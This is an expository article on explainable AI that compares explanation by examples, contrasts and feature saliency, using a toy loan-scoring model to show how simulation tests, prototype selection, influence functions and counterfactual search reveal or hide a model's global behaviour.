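# Examples, contrasts and feature saliency as ways of explaining an AI system's overall behaviour

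## What global understanding of a model means and how it is tested

Explainable AI is a field of computer science that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Researchers in the field usually study models that have learned from data, such as a classifier that sorts loan applications into approvals and rejections or a program that estimates the price of a house. Such a model may contain millions of numbers, and seeing them would not help a loan officer understand what it does. Researchers therefore give the officer an explanation, which is information they select or compute from the model's inputs and outputs.

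The form an explanation takes is its explanation mode. An explanation by *examples* shows some inputs together with the model's output for each, and it answers the question of what the model usually does. A *contrast* shows a difference in the input that changes the output, and answers the question of what would have to be different for the result to change. *Feature saliency*, also called feature attribution, gives each part of an input a score for how much it affected the output, and so answers the question of which parts counted. With images the scores usually appear as a heat map over the picture. Other modes exist, rules among them, but when Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, went through 97 papers that tested explanations on people, they met feature scores most often, with examples and counterfactuals among the other main types. (A counterfactual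 is a changed version of an input, as close to the original as possible, that receives a different output.)

Explanations also differ in whether they account for a single output (local) or for what the model does across its whole range of inputs (global). In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) illustrated local explanation with a rejected loan application, where somebody wants the reasons for one decision. Their global example was astronomers who want to know which features govern the formation of galaxies. They expected global understanding to matter most for science and for detecting bias.

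An explanation's mode is largely independent of its scope. In *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey written in 2022, Ma (2024) lists examples as both global and local explanations. A few representative cases, shown to users before they start work, give a global picture of the model, while the training cases most similar to the one at hand explain a single prediction. Feature scores can also be given for the whole model or for one input. Ma classes counterfactuals as local because people mostly want one after a particular result has disappointed them.

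### A loan model with a hidden rule

For example, a toy model scores loan applicants on income, debt and whether they have defaulted before, with all sums in thousands. The score is income minus debt minus 30 for applicants with no past default, and income minus *three times* debt minus 30 for those with one. The model approves applicants who score 0 or more.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Past default | Score | Decision |
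|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | no | 20 | approve |
| B | 50 | 10 | yes | −10 | reject |
| C | 40 | 5 | no | 5 | approve |
| D | 35 | 10 | no | −5 | reject |
| E | 90 | 10 | yes | 30 | approve |
| F | 30 | 20 | yes | −60 | reject |

The global fact for a user to discover is that a past default triples the weight of debt. A user who sees the applicants and the decisions, but not the formula, could easily conclude instead that debt always counts once and that a past default deducts a flat 20 points. That rule fits all six decisions and five of the six scores. It gives the correct scores for B and E because both have debts of 10, and tripling a debt of 10 deducts the same extra 20 points. It gets F's score wrong but still rejects F, so the user can't detect the mistake from the decisions alone.

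### Patterns, causes and hidden parts

Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, reviewed about forty years of research on how people come to understand automated systems. They suggested that examples establish a pattern, which is most useful to someone new to the system, while contrasts establish a cause. They likened a contrast to a scientific experiment in which only one thing is varied, so that any difference in the result must come from that change.

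In the loan table, applicants with a default seem to need more income. B, who has defaulted, is rejected with an income of 50, while C is approved with 40. E, who has also defaulted, is approved with 90. A user cannot tell whether the default is responsible by comparing two rows. A and B have the same debt but differ in both income and record. Isolating the effect of the default requires an invented applicant who is identical to B except for a clear record. The model would give this applicant a score of 10 and approve the loan, so the default is the reason B was rejected.

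The contrast identifies a cause in only one case. The flat 20-point charge would produce exactly the same change, from −10 to 10, so the contrast does not help the user discover the tripled weight. Mueller and colleagues write, as a principle for designers, that the two kinds of example "may play a different role", but they did not run an experiment comparing the two.

Mueller and colleagues argue that much of feature saliency is a form of contrast. One common way to make a heat map is to erase or cover each region of an image in turn and record how much the output changes. The larger the change, the higher the region's saliency, so each saliency value comes from comparing the output with and without that region. For applicant B, setting the debt to zero raises the applicant's score from −10 to 20, so debt receives a saliency of 30.

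The point holds for saliency made by hiding or altering parts of the input, but fits less well where the scores come straight from a model's own coefficients. Even where it holds, a user reading a counterfactual sees the altered input and the new output, while a user reading a heat map sees only the sizes of the changes and must guess what the altered inputs were. That may be one reason why the self-explanation scorecard that Mueller and colleagues present, which ranks explanations by the reasoning they support, places heat maps just one level above no explanation.

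### Mental models

Whatever the mode of explanation, the user forms a mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves that they use to predict it. This picture need not include how the system works internally. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refrigerator, whose controls people manage well without knowing the thermodynamics. But a mental model does have to let the user answer what-if questions about how the system would react to a different input.

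Their own experiment is a good test of how much people can learn from examples alone. They showed 1,250 participants a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, ranked by one of 25 algorithms, and told them nothing about the algorithm. After some practice with feedback, each participant saw pairs of new posts and picked the one that the algorithm would rank higher, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants averaged 85% accuracy for some algorithms and 54% for the rest.

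People could predict a ranking by writing quality, as judged by a large language model, but could hardly predict a ranking by the share of commas in the punctuation. Complexity did not explain the difference. Accuracy depended on whether the idea behind the ranking comes readily to mind, whether it is a single coherent idea, and whether people apply it in the same way as the algorithm. When any one of these conditions failed, accuracy fell to near chance.

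In one of the unpredictable algorithms, as in the loan model, one feature decided how another counted. The algorithm put well-written posts at the top or the bottom depending on whether they had more than the median number of likes. Accuracy on it did not get above about 60%. Reversing a feature's effect is a stranger rule than tripling its weight, but the result still suggests that users may struggle to find the loan rule by looking at rows of a table.

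Popowski and colleagues also asked participants what they thought the algorithm was doing. About 8% were at least 80% accurate even though their theory matched the real algorithm poorly or not at all. When the algorithm ranked by likes, for instance, people often named retweets, replies and views, which tend to rise and fall with likes. The flat 20-point charge is a similar mistake, and it gives right answers as long as the applicants with defaults have debts of about 10.

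### The two simulation tests

If a mental model is for predicting, it can be tested by asking the person who holds it for predictions. Doshi-Velez and Kim described two such tests. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the AI model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person receives an input, the AI model's output and an explanation, and must say what change to the input would produce a different output.

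Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output for input *x*. A forward simulation succeeds if the person's answer equals *f*(*x*). A counterfactual simulation succeeds if the person edits *x* into an input *x′* for which *f*(*x′*) differs from *f*(*x*). *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) uses definitions like these for models with two possible outputs, and its participants could alter only one feature.

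How much either test reveals depends on its items. For example, a new loan applicant might have an income of 80, a debt of 20 and a past default. The true score is 80 − 60 − 30 = −10, a rejection. A user who believes in the flat charge computes 80 − 20 − 30 − 20 = 10 and predicts an approval, so this item distinguishes that user from one who knows the true rule. With a debt of 10, both users would give the same answer and the tester could not tell them apart.

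Counterfactual simulation can fail to distinguish a user who understands the model from one who doesn't. Suppose two users are asked how far B's debt must fall for the model to approve. Since debt counts three times, a cut from 10 to 6 is enough (50 − 18 − 30 = 2). The user who believes debt carries a flat charge thinks that B must clear it entirely. Clearing it also turns the rejection into an approval, so a tester who checks only whether the output changed, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues did, will mark both users correct. To tell them apart, a tester would have to ask for the smallest sufficient change.

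In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) avoided the difficulty by showing participants an original input, the model's output for it, and an edited version of the input, then asking them to predict the output for the edited version. One such question is "What happens to B if the debt drops to 6?", which the user with the flat charge gets wrong. They chose this task mainly because it is easier to run on a large scale than one in which people invent the edits.

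Forward simulation is easy to run badly, partly because some explanations practically give away the answer. LIME, a popular saliency method that fits a simple linear model around one input, reports a predicted probability along with its scores, so a participant who sees the LIME output for a test case can read off the prediction. Hase and Bansal therefore gave explanations only for cases that were not in the test. Participants first studied 16 inputs with the model's outputs but no explanations, and predicted the outputs for a set of new inputs. They then studied the same 16 with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The design is meant to ensure that any improvement comes from the explanations, since participants had already seen everything else. The test sets also contained equal numbers of right and wrong model outputs, so that participants could not score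 well by working out the true answer and ignoring the model.

The result of such a test is accuracy with explanations minus accuracy without them. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) recommend using this difference to compare explanations that otherwise have little in common. They apply it to language models, with a second language model in place of the human participant. This makes the test cheaper but doesn't show how well people would do.

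*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) points out that simulation tests examine two properties together, intelligibility and faithfulness (how accurately the explanation describes what the model does). A low score therefore does not show whether the explanation misdescribed the model or was accurate but too hard to use. Bin Rawshan and colleagues held faithfulness constant by picking test cases so that the explanation agreed with the model on 90% of them. A participant who applied the explanation without error would have scored 90%.

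Rong and colleagues list several narrower tests from their 97 papers, in which people say which features the model uses, say how a change in one feature would move the output, or predict when the model will be wrong. The second test applies directly to the loan model, where a tester could ask whether an extra thousand of debt hurts an applicant more if that applicant has defaulted before. People who have found the tripled weight will say yes, unlike those who believe in the flat charge.

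### Why satisfaction, assisted accuracy and unaided prediction differ

Many studies do not test prediction. Some ask users how satisfied they are or how well they feel they understand the system, and others measure how well people do a job with the model's output in front of them. These measures do not always agree with each other or with tests of prediction.

People's sense of how well they understand a model generally doesn't match their tested understanding. In the papers that Rong and colleagues surveyed, explanations tended to raise the former, while results on the latter were mixed. More recently, *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a comparison in which perceived explainability was strongly associated with trust but only modestly with accuracy on the task. Psychologists have described a related weakness, the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how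 well they understand complex systems.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested directly whether people's satisfaction with explanations reflects how much the explanations help them learn. They asked 189 people to choose the best ages for invented individuals and couples to claim US Social Security, the state pension. During practice, an AI agent gave one group real reasons, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. A second group got empty explanations, such as that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run, when the screen already gave 70 as the right answer. A third group got no explanations. Everyone then took a test without help. The group with real reasons missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, the group with empty explanations by 3.05 and the group with none by 2.87. Yet the first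 two groups were equally satisfied with the agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

The 2.52 warrants caution. On this measure, the advantage over empty explanations was statistically significant, but the advantage over no explanations was not, although it was significant in the bonuses that participants earned for accuracy. The finding about satisfaction is firmer and agrees with what Hase and Bansal found five years earlier. Their participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons behind an output. For the text data, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, a range that includes no change.

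Fluent wording can mislead in a similar way. Hong and Roth had one model predict another model's answers. Its predictions were right 10 to 17 percentage points more often when it was given a stock sentence quoting the most influential sentence of a passage than when it was given no explanation. A smoother paraphrase of the selected evidence, written by a language model, raised the match rate by about 2 points.

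People's accuracy on a task when they can see the model's output is an objective measure, but it doesn't measure how well they understand the model. Imagine a loan officer who sees that the model has rejected B and must judge whether B would repay. If the model is good, an officer who copies it will do well without knowing about the tripled weight, but copying does harm if the model is wrong about B. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021, with more than 1,500 participants, that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's decisions even when the decisions were incorrect.

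Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested how accurately the same 236 people could estimate house prices and predict the AI's estimates. Some participants received feature scores, some received ordinary counterfactuals, and some received interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values for each feature instead of a single changed house. A control group received no explanation. In the first round, participants saw the AI's price and estimated the true one, and the group with interval counterfactuals came significantly closer than the control group. In the second round, participants had to predict the AI's price without seeing it, and no group did better than any other.

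The study treats the first result as a gain in model understanding, which seems generous. The interval explanations evidently helped people use a prediction they could see. When choosing between the AI's estimate and their own, the same group also let the AI decide more often than the control group did, provided that all the information about the house was shown. But if they had learned how the AI sets prices in general, that knowledge should have shown in the second round. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) more cautiously scores prediction accuracy, understanding of the model and recognition of its weak spots separately.

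In an "unaided" test, the explanation may be hidden along with the model's output or left on the screen. Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared 340 people's forward simulation with and without the explanation in view. Participants who had learned a model of mushroom types through a decision tree, a branching set of if-then rules, predicted 78.7% of its outputs correctly with the tree in view and 63.9% from memory. For those who had learned through a list of weights, one for each feature, seeing the list made no significant difference. On a second model, which graded wines, people who had learned from weights did better from memory than people who had learned from rules (72.3% against 63.9%).

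Participants did worse at counterfactual simulation throughout. On the wine model, those given weights flipped the output in 43.6% of trials, and those given rules in 26.8%. The raw percentages somewhat exaggerate the gap between the two tests, because a guess in forward simulation is right half the time, while a random edit may seldom flip the output. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to having to reason backwards from a desired output to the input that would produce it.

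## How examples are chosen to show typical, unusual and extreme cases

A model may have handled millions of inputs, but a screen can show only about ten, so any explanation by examples depends on a rule for selecting them. Two rules applied to the same model can give users quite different mental models of it. Mueller and colleagues warn that random examples may not help at all.

*What Makes a Good Example?* (Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette, 2026) illustrates the main options with the category "mammal". A teacher who wants typical cases picks dogs and cats. One who wants two animals that together resemble as many mammals as possible might pick otters and elephants, and one who wants the widest spread picks bats and whales. A learner who assumed that bats and whales were typical would misunderstand the category. Users of an AI system could likewise mistake extreme cases for typical ones if the interface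 doesn't show how the cases were selected.

### Prototypes and criticisms

A prototype is a typical case of its group. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argued that prototypes alone rarely convey a complicated dataset, and that people also need criticisms, which are cases the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, finds both.

The method starts from a similarity function *k*(*x*, *y*), which is high for similar cases and near 0 for very different ones. For a dataset of *n* cases *x* and a set of *m* candidate prototypes *z*, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

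MMD² = (1/*n*²) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) − (2/*nm*) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) + (1/*m*²) Σ *k*(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)

where each sum runs over all pairs. In words, this is the average similarity within the dataset, minus twice the average similarity between the dataset and the prototypes, plus the average similarity among the prototypes. MMD-critic looks for the prototypes that make it smallest. The middle term rewards prototypes that resemble many cases, while the last penalises prototypes that resemble each other, so the method doesn't return the same typical case five times over. Trying every subset of a large dataset would take too long, so MMD-critic adds prototypes one at a time and takes whichever helps most at each step.

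To find criticisms, it computes for each remaining case

*w*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) − (1/*m*) Σ *k*(*x*, *z*ⱼ)

This "witness function", *w*, compares how densely the dataset and the prototypes are packed around *x*. It is well above 0 where the prototypes underrepresent cases like *x* and well below 0 where they overrepresent them. MMD-critic picks as criticisms the cases where *w* is furthest from 0 in either direction. It also adds a bonus for variety (the log-determinant of the criticisms' similarity matrix) so that the criticisms aren't all alike.

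For the loan table, let the similarity of two applicants be exp(−*d*²/400), where *d*² is the squared difference in income plus the squared difference in debt. Of the fifteen possible pairs of prototypes, A and D give the smallest squared MMD, 0.07. With these prototypes, the witness function is 0.13 for E, −0.11 for B, −0.05 for C and 0.02 for F. The first criticism is therefore E, whose income is far above everyone else's.

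A user would see a typical approval (A), a typical rejection (D) and an unusual approval (E). All three owe 10, so the selection doesn't show how debt affects the decision or how a past default changes that effect. Halving the similarity when records differ doesn't help, because the prototypes become B and D, the criticism is still E, and these three also owe 10.

The formulas also contain nothing about the model's outputs. Run on the whole table, MMD-critic summarises who applies for loans, and a designer who wants to show how the model treats them has to run it on approved and rejected applicants separately. An older method by Bien and Tibshirani (2011) brings the classes in directly. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes it, the method draws a ball around each prototype and adds up three costs:

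- the cases that no prototype of their own class covers,
- the cases that prototypes of another class cover by mistake,
- the number of prototypes, multiplied by a weight that the designer sets.

A heavier weight gives a shorter list with more exceptions. If the classes are the model's outputs rather than the correct answers, the prototypes describe the model, including its mistakes.

Kim and colleagues tested their selections on four people. Each question showed pictures of six species of one kind of animal, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and the participant had to assign a new picture to one of the species. Participants were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes only, and 55% with the same number of random pictures. With a hundred pictures of every species, they were right only 56% of the time. They answered fastest with prototypes alone, taking 1.04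 minutes per question, compared with 1.37 minutes when criticisms were added.

Four participants are too few to show whether criticisms help, especially when their scores varied so widely. Jitkrittum (2017) listed the number of participants among the open questions in slides about the paper. The task also tested whether people understood the groups of pictures, not whether they could predict a model's output.

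Later work has measured more directly how much of a model's behaviour a set of prototypes captures. The test gives each new input the class of its closest prototype and counts how often that class matches the model's prediction. *Alike Parts* (2026) applies this test to prototypes selected using feature importance, which gives more weight to similarity in the features that influence the model's predictions. Agreement tended to be higher than with ordinary prototypes, but the difference could have been due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.068). The idea is still sensible, because in the loan model a similarity function that gave debt its real weight would at least be less likely to return three applicants with identical debts.

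### Nearest neighbours

Nearest neighbours, unlike prototypes, depend on the input that the user asks about. The interface finds the known cases most similar to that input and shows them with their outputs. This is a local explanation, though someone who looks up enough inputs may learn about the model's behaviour more widely. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) presents such an interface for a classifier of electrocardiograms, which shows the neighbours along with aggregate information about them. Neighbours with mixed outputs suggest that the input lies in a region where the model's answer could easily have been different.

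With numerical outputs, a user can turn neighbours into a prediction. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, write the natural estimate as an average weighted by similarity:

estimate = Σ *ρ*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *ρ*ᵢ

where *y*ᵢ is the output for neighbour *i* and *ρ*ᵢ its similarity to the input in question. In the loan table, the two applicants closest to B in income and debt are A, with a similarity of 0.78, and C, with 0.73. Their scores of 20 and 5 give an estimate of about 13, an approval, when the model in fact scores B at −10. If the interface considers only applicants who have also defaulted, the neighbours are F and E, and the estimate falls to about −55. The decision is now right, but the score is further off than before.

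Zhang and colleagues attribute this kind of error to neighbours that differ from the input in several attributes at once, so that the user can't tell how much each difference is worth. Estate agents have the same problem with comparable houses, and correct for it by adjusting the known price for each difference. The researchers' interface made such adjustments step by step, using the model's outputs at each step from the neighbour to the house in question. People estimated more accurately with these adjusted neighbours than with unadjusted ones.

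Neighbours can also make a wrong output look reasonable. In two experiments with 349 people, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) found that participants rated a classifier's mistakes as more correct when they saw similar training cases beside them. This is to be expected, because if a classifier mistakes a sloppy 4 for a 9, the cases it treats as similar will tend to be 9s that look like sloppy 4s, which make the mistake seem understandable. These cases may fairly explain why the model erred, but they do little to warn anyone that it errs on sloppy 4s in general.

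### The training cases that most influenced an output

Influence is an attempt to measure which training cases mattered, rather than guess from similarity. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) defines the influence of a training case on an output as the model's loss (a number for how wrong it is) on that output after retraining without the case, minus its loss with the case included. A positive value means that the case supported the prediction, since the model does worse without it. Retraining once for every training case would take far too much computation, so most methods follow Koh and Liang (2017), who estimated the change from the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight of one training case.

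The loan model is a fixed formula, but a program could instead have learned its scoring from the six rows. The flat 20-point charge fits every applicant's score except F's, so without F the program could just as well have learned that charge. Removing any other single row would not have this effect. A good influence method should therefore return F when a user asks about a defaulter with a large debt, but the user would still have to work out why F matters.

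Real influence rankings can be repetitive. In *AIDE*, the four most influential training cases for a spam message are near-copies of one another, so the user learns only that people had labelled similar texts as spam. To get more variety, Nematov and colleagues sort influential cases into four groups, by whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether they have the same label as the input. For a prediction that seems correct, their system shows supporting cases with both labels, to give the user a sense of the boundary between them. When the prediction is ambiguous, it shows supporting cases with the predicted label beside opposing cases with the other label, so the user can weigh the two possible answers. When the prediction is wrong, it draws on all four groups.

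Another problem is repetition. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) found that influence methods repeatedly return the same few high-loss training cases, often mislabelled or ambiguous ones, whatever input the user asks about. Methods that suppress these cases became less faithful, which makes sense because a mislabelled case can affect many outputs. Such a case may help show what is wrong with the model, even though it explains any single output poorly.

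*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) deliberately flipped some training labels to test whether influence functions could detect them. For one misread handwritten digit, the ten most harmful training cases all had flipped labels. For one misclassified chest X-ray, only three of the ten did, and the others included scans with odd patterns or artefacts. These are single illustrations, but they suggest that a list of harmful cases is easier to interpret for simple images than for medical ones.

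In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) asked whether the top-ranked texts in an influence ranking are worth showing to people. They trained three small language models further on a public set of instructions and selected ten training texts to explain each of 1,000 outputs. They scored each selection by how closely a weighted mix of its texts' gradients matched the gradient of the output. A text's gradient is the change in the model's parameters that training on it would favour. A score of 0 decibels means the selection is no better than using no examples.

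The ten most influential texts scored about −22 decibels with either of two influence methods, while ten random texts scored −2.6. Selecting for coverage, so that every influential text had something similar in the selection, raised the score by 2 or 3 decibels, still far below random. Texts that shared many words with the input scored 22, and combining word overlap with coverage scored 30.

The gap is probably this large partly because of how the score works. Schoenegger and Roth require the weights in the mix to add up to 1, so texts with very large gradients are bound to overshoot. The *least* influential texts did better than random ones, at about −0.1, but this seems to be because they convey almost nothing. Their experiment included no users either. But their advice to judge the selection separately from the ranking seems right, because a list can correctly name the ten most influential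 texts and still be a bad set to read.

### Extreme and borderline cases

A simpler rule is to sort the cases by the model's score and show the top and bottom. Researchers use it to find the texts that most strongly activate part of a language model. Some strategy summaries, which use a few situations to show how a game-playing agent acts in general, rank situations in a similar way. Extreme cases quickly show what the model treats as best and worst, and a user may notice if the top of the list is absurd.

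In the loan table, the extremes are E, with a score of 30, and F, with −60. E earns 60 more than F and owes 10 less, which together account for the 90-point gap. The gap fits the true rule for defaulters, under which income counts once and debt three times, but it fits equally well with a rule under which each unit of income is worth 1.5 points and debt nothing. Extreme cases tend to differ in many ways at once, because a case usually gets an extreme score by having several things in its favour or against it. E and F have also both defaulted, so comparing them can't show the effect of a default. A user might even conclude that a default doesn't matter as long as income is high.

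The opposite rule is to show cases near the decision boundary, where the output switches from one class to another. These cases show how small a change can alter the result. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) gives the similar example of mushroom pickers who compare an edible mushroom with a picture of the toadstool that looks most like it. They would learn less from a toadstool that looks nothing like the edible kind.

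The loan applicants closest to the boundary are C, at 5, and D, at −5. They show that an income of 40 with a debt of 5 is just enough for approval and that an income of 35 with a debt of 10 is not. Neither has defaulted, so they sit on either side of the boundary for applicants with a clear record, where income equals debt plus 30. A user can't tell from them that defaulters face a different boundary, where income equals three times debt plus 30. Borderline cases also don't show how common they are. A user who sees only C and D may think that all the model's decisions are close, although F misses approval by 60 points.

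### A selection that reveals the loan rule

Since the flat 20-point charge fits every decision in the table, a selection can reveal the tripled weight only if it shows scores and includes F. The user also needs B and E, who have equal debts, to see that one unit of income is worth one point for defaulters. F earns 20 less than B, owes 10 more and scores 50 lower, so the extra debt must account for the other 30 points. The user must also compare C and D to see that debt counts only once for everyone else, and few loan officers would make all these comparisons unprompted.

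Four applicants with the same income make it much easier. The last of them is B, and the other three are invented.

| Income | Debt | Past default | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | no | 20 | approve |
| 50 | 10 | no | 10 | approve |
| 50 | 0 | yes | 20 | approve |
| 50 | 10 | yes | −10 | reject |

A debt of 10 lowers the score by 10 points if the record is clear and by 30 points if there is a default. A default has no effect when there is no debt, so a fixed penalty for defaults can't explain the scores.

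The user still needs the scores to rule out a flat charge from this set, because a flat charge of 20 would produce the same four decisions. If the user sees only the decisions, a better case to pair with B is a defaulter with an income of 35 and no debt, whom the model approves with a score of 5. A flat charge would have to be at most 5 points for this applicant to be approved and more than 10 for B to be rejected. The two cases therefore rule out every flat charge, for a user who already knows how the model scores people with clear records.

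However, somebody who knew the rule picked these cases. A designer who doesn't know it could vary every pair of features, but a model with 20 features has 190 pairs. Bayesian Teaching instead models the learner and computes which cases would teach them most. *I-CEE* (2023) describes a system of this kind for image classifiers. It estimates how informative each training image would be for a user with a given level of expertise, so it shows different images to different people.

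Qiu and colleagues asked 24 people to pick examples for teaching trainees about invented creatures, which varied along a single scale from one extreme form to another. When people could pick only one example, they chose the midpoint most often, in 26.4% of trials, and each of the two extremes in 12.5%. With two picks, they most often chose both extremes, and with three, both extremes and the middle. Qiu and colleagues compared these choices with several selection rules. The closest matches were the rule that favours examples that jointly resemble the whole category and a mixture of that rule with spread. Pure typicality and pure spread matched less well.

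If learners expect teachers to choose examples this way, they may assume that any two or three examples show the full range of a model's behaviour. An interface that shows prototypes would then lead them to underestimate that range. Qiu and colleagues studied only the teachers, so this effect on learners is a guess. Their creatures also varied in only one dimension, so examples from both ends and the middle covered the whole range. For the loan model, applicants E and F are at the two ends of the score scale, but showing them with one from the middle, such as C, would still not reveal the rule.

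### Known failures and confusable classes

Users also need to know where a model goes wrong, and Mueller and colleagues recommend showing people both how a system works and how it doesn't. A set of known failures can show where it goes wrong if someone has the correct answers, which in the loan case means knowing who would have repaid. If B had gone on to repay a loan from another bank, rejecting B would count as a failure, and it could show users that the model is too hard on some defaulters. The set can't show the error rate, because ten failures look the same whether the model is wrong once in a thousand cases or once in five.

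Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, tested examples shown when a neural network failed to recognise a drawing. The study involved 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw something and the network tries to recognise it. If the network fails to recognise someone's avocado, a *normative* explanation, of the kind illustrated on Microsoft's *Image recognition* page, shows avocados from the network's training drawings, so the user can see what the network had learned an avocado looks like. A *comparative* explanation shows training drawings from other classes that the network might have confused with the user's drawing.

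People who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better, and they rated its capability higher. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinions of the system. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and may have surprised users.

All of these measure opinion, and it's odd to count a higher opinion of the network as a gain when it has just failed. Avocado drawings from the training set show the user how to draw a better avocado, but not what the network mistook the drawing for, which the user would need to know to predict its next mistake. Zhang and colleagues interpret the result in the same way, saying that comparative examples reveal the AI's limitations more effectively.

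*EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for lay users, calls the comparative examples counterfactual examples. The label is loose, because a counterfactual stays close to the original, while these drawings came from other people and could differ from the user's avocado in dozens of strokes.

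## How contrasts locate the boundary between outputs

People who ask why something happened often have an alternative in mind. Someone who asks why the model rejected B probably expected an approval and wants to know what made the difference. Miller's survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), calls the outcome that occurred the *fact* and the expected one the *foil*.

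The terms come from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who argued in 1990 that a question with a foil is generally easier to answer than one without. Miller's example is a program that sorts pictures of beetles, spiders and other arthropods. To explain why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", one need only point out the six legs. To explain why it chose "beetle" at all, one would also have to mention whatever separates beetles from other six-legged animals.

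People often leave the foil unstated. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean "rather than the window" or "rather than leave it closed", and the two need different answers. The loan model has two outputs, so there is only one possible foil. With a classifier that recognises hundreds of kinds of drawing, the user has to name a foil or the interface has to infer it.

Miller writes that people request only contrastive explanations, but Van Bouwel and Weber, whose work he discusses, think that people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them and plain ones when they are curious. If they are right, contrasts suit a rejected applicant better than someone who wants to know how the model behaves in general, because the latter may have no alternative outcome in mind.

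### Finding the nearest input with a different output

A foil is a different output, and a counterfactual is a different input that produces it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell described how to search for one. For an input *x* and a desired output *y′*, they look for the changed input *x′* that solves

min over *x′*, max over *λ*:  *λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

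The squared term measures how far the model's output for *x′* is from the desired output *y′*, and *d* measures how far *x′* is from the original input. The number *λ* sets how much the squared term counts. The program finds the best *x′* for a given *λ*, raises *λ*, and repeats until the output is close enough to *y′*.

For applicant B, let *f* be the score and *y′* be 0, the lowest score that the model approves. Suppose that only income may change and that 20 of income counts as one unit of distance. With *λ* at 0.01, the best *x′* has an income 7.5 higher than B's. Its score is −2.5, which the model still rejects, because at this setting the extra distance needed to reach *y′* outweighs the benefit of getting closer to it. With *λ* at 0.1, the rise in income is 9.75. As *λ* grows, the rise approaches 10, which would take B exactly to the boundary.

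The squared term also penalises overshooting. If B had a clear record, the score would be 10, so a search restricted to clear records would lower B's income by 10 to bring the score back to 0. A user could conclude that earning less helps. A designer can prevent this by penalising only scores below the threshold.

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals to help people understand a decision about them, contest it, or get a better one next time. They wrote that counterfactuals "do not attempt to convey the logic involved", and considered this an advantage because nobody has to examine the model's internals. Using counterfactuals to teach people how a model behaves overall therefore goes beyond their original purpose.

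### How the distance measure chooses the boundary point

Changing any one of the three features would get B approved. The table gives the size of each change under two distance measures. Both measures count a change of 20 in income as one unit, and a change in the default feature as one unit. For debt, one unit is a change of 5 in the first measure and 10 in the second.

| Change to B | New score | Distance if debt is divided by 5 | Distance if debt is divided by 10 |
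|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises by 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Debt falls by 3.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Default removed | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The nearest counterfactual is the rise in income under the first measure and the cut in debt under the second. The model is the same in both cases, but the user sees a different point on its boundary.

The choice also affects whether the user can discover the loan rule. Someone who believes in the flat 20-point charge would predict that B needs 10 more income, so the income counterfactual seems to confirm the mistake. But they would also predict that B must clear the whole debt, so a counterfactual that cuts it by only 3.33 contradicts their belief. A designer who decides, perhaps without much thought, how many thousands of debt make one unit therefore also decides whether the user sees this contradiction.

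Both measures add up the absolute changes, which tends to concentrate the change in a few features, while adding up squared changes tends to spread it out. With debt divided by 5, the smallest change by the squared measure would be to raise B's income by 6.4 and cut the debt by 1.2. This is a third point on the boundary, and it is harder to learn from because two features change at once.

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They looked for the smallest change to each student's data that would bring the prediction to the average. One student with an above-average prediction had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. Plain squared distance led to an exam score of 45.9 and an impossible grade average of −1.6.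 Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a large change in grade average added little to the distance.

They recommended dividing each feature's absolute change by its median absolute deviation, the median distance of the cases from that feature's median. A change of a given size then counts for less in a feature that varies a lot across people. With this measure, the contrast for the same student kept the grade average unchanged and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

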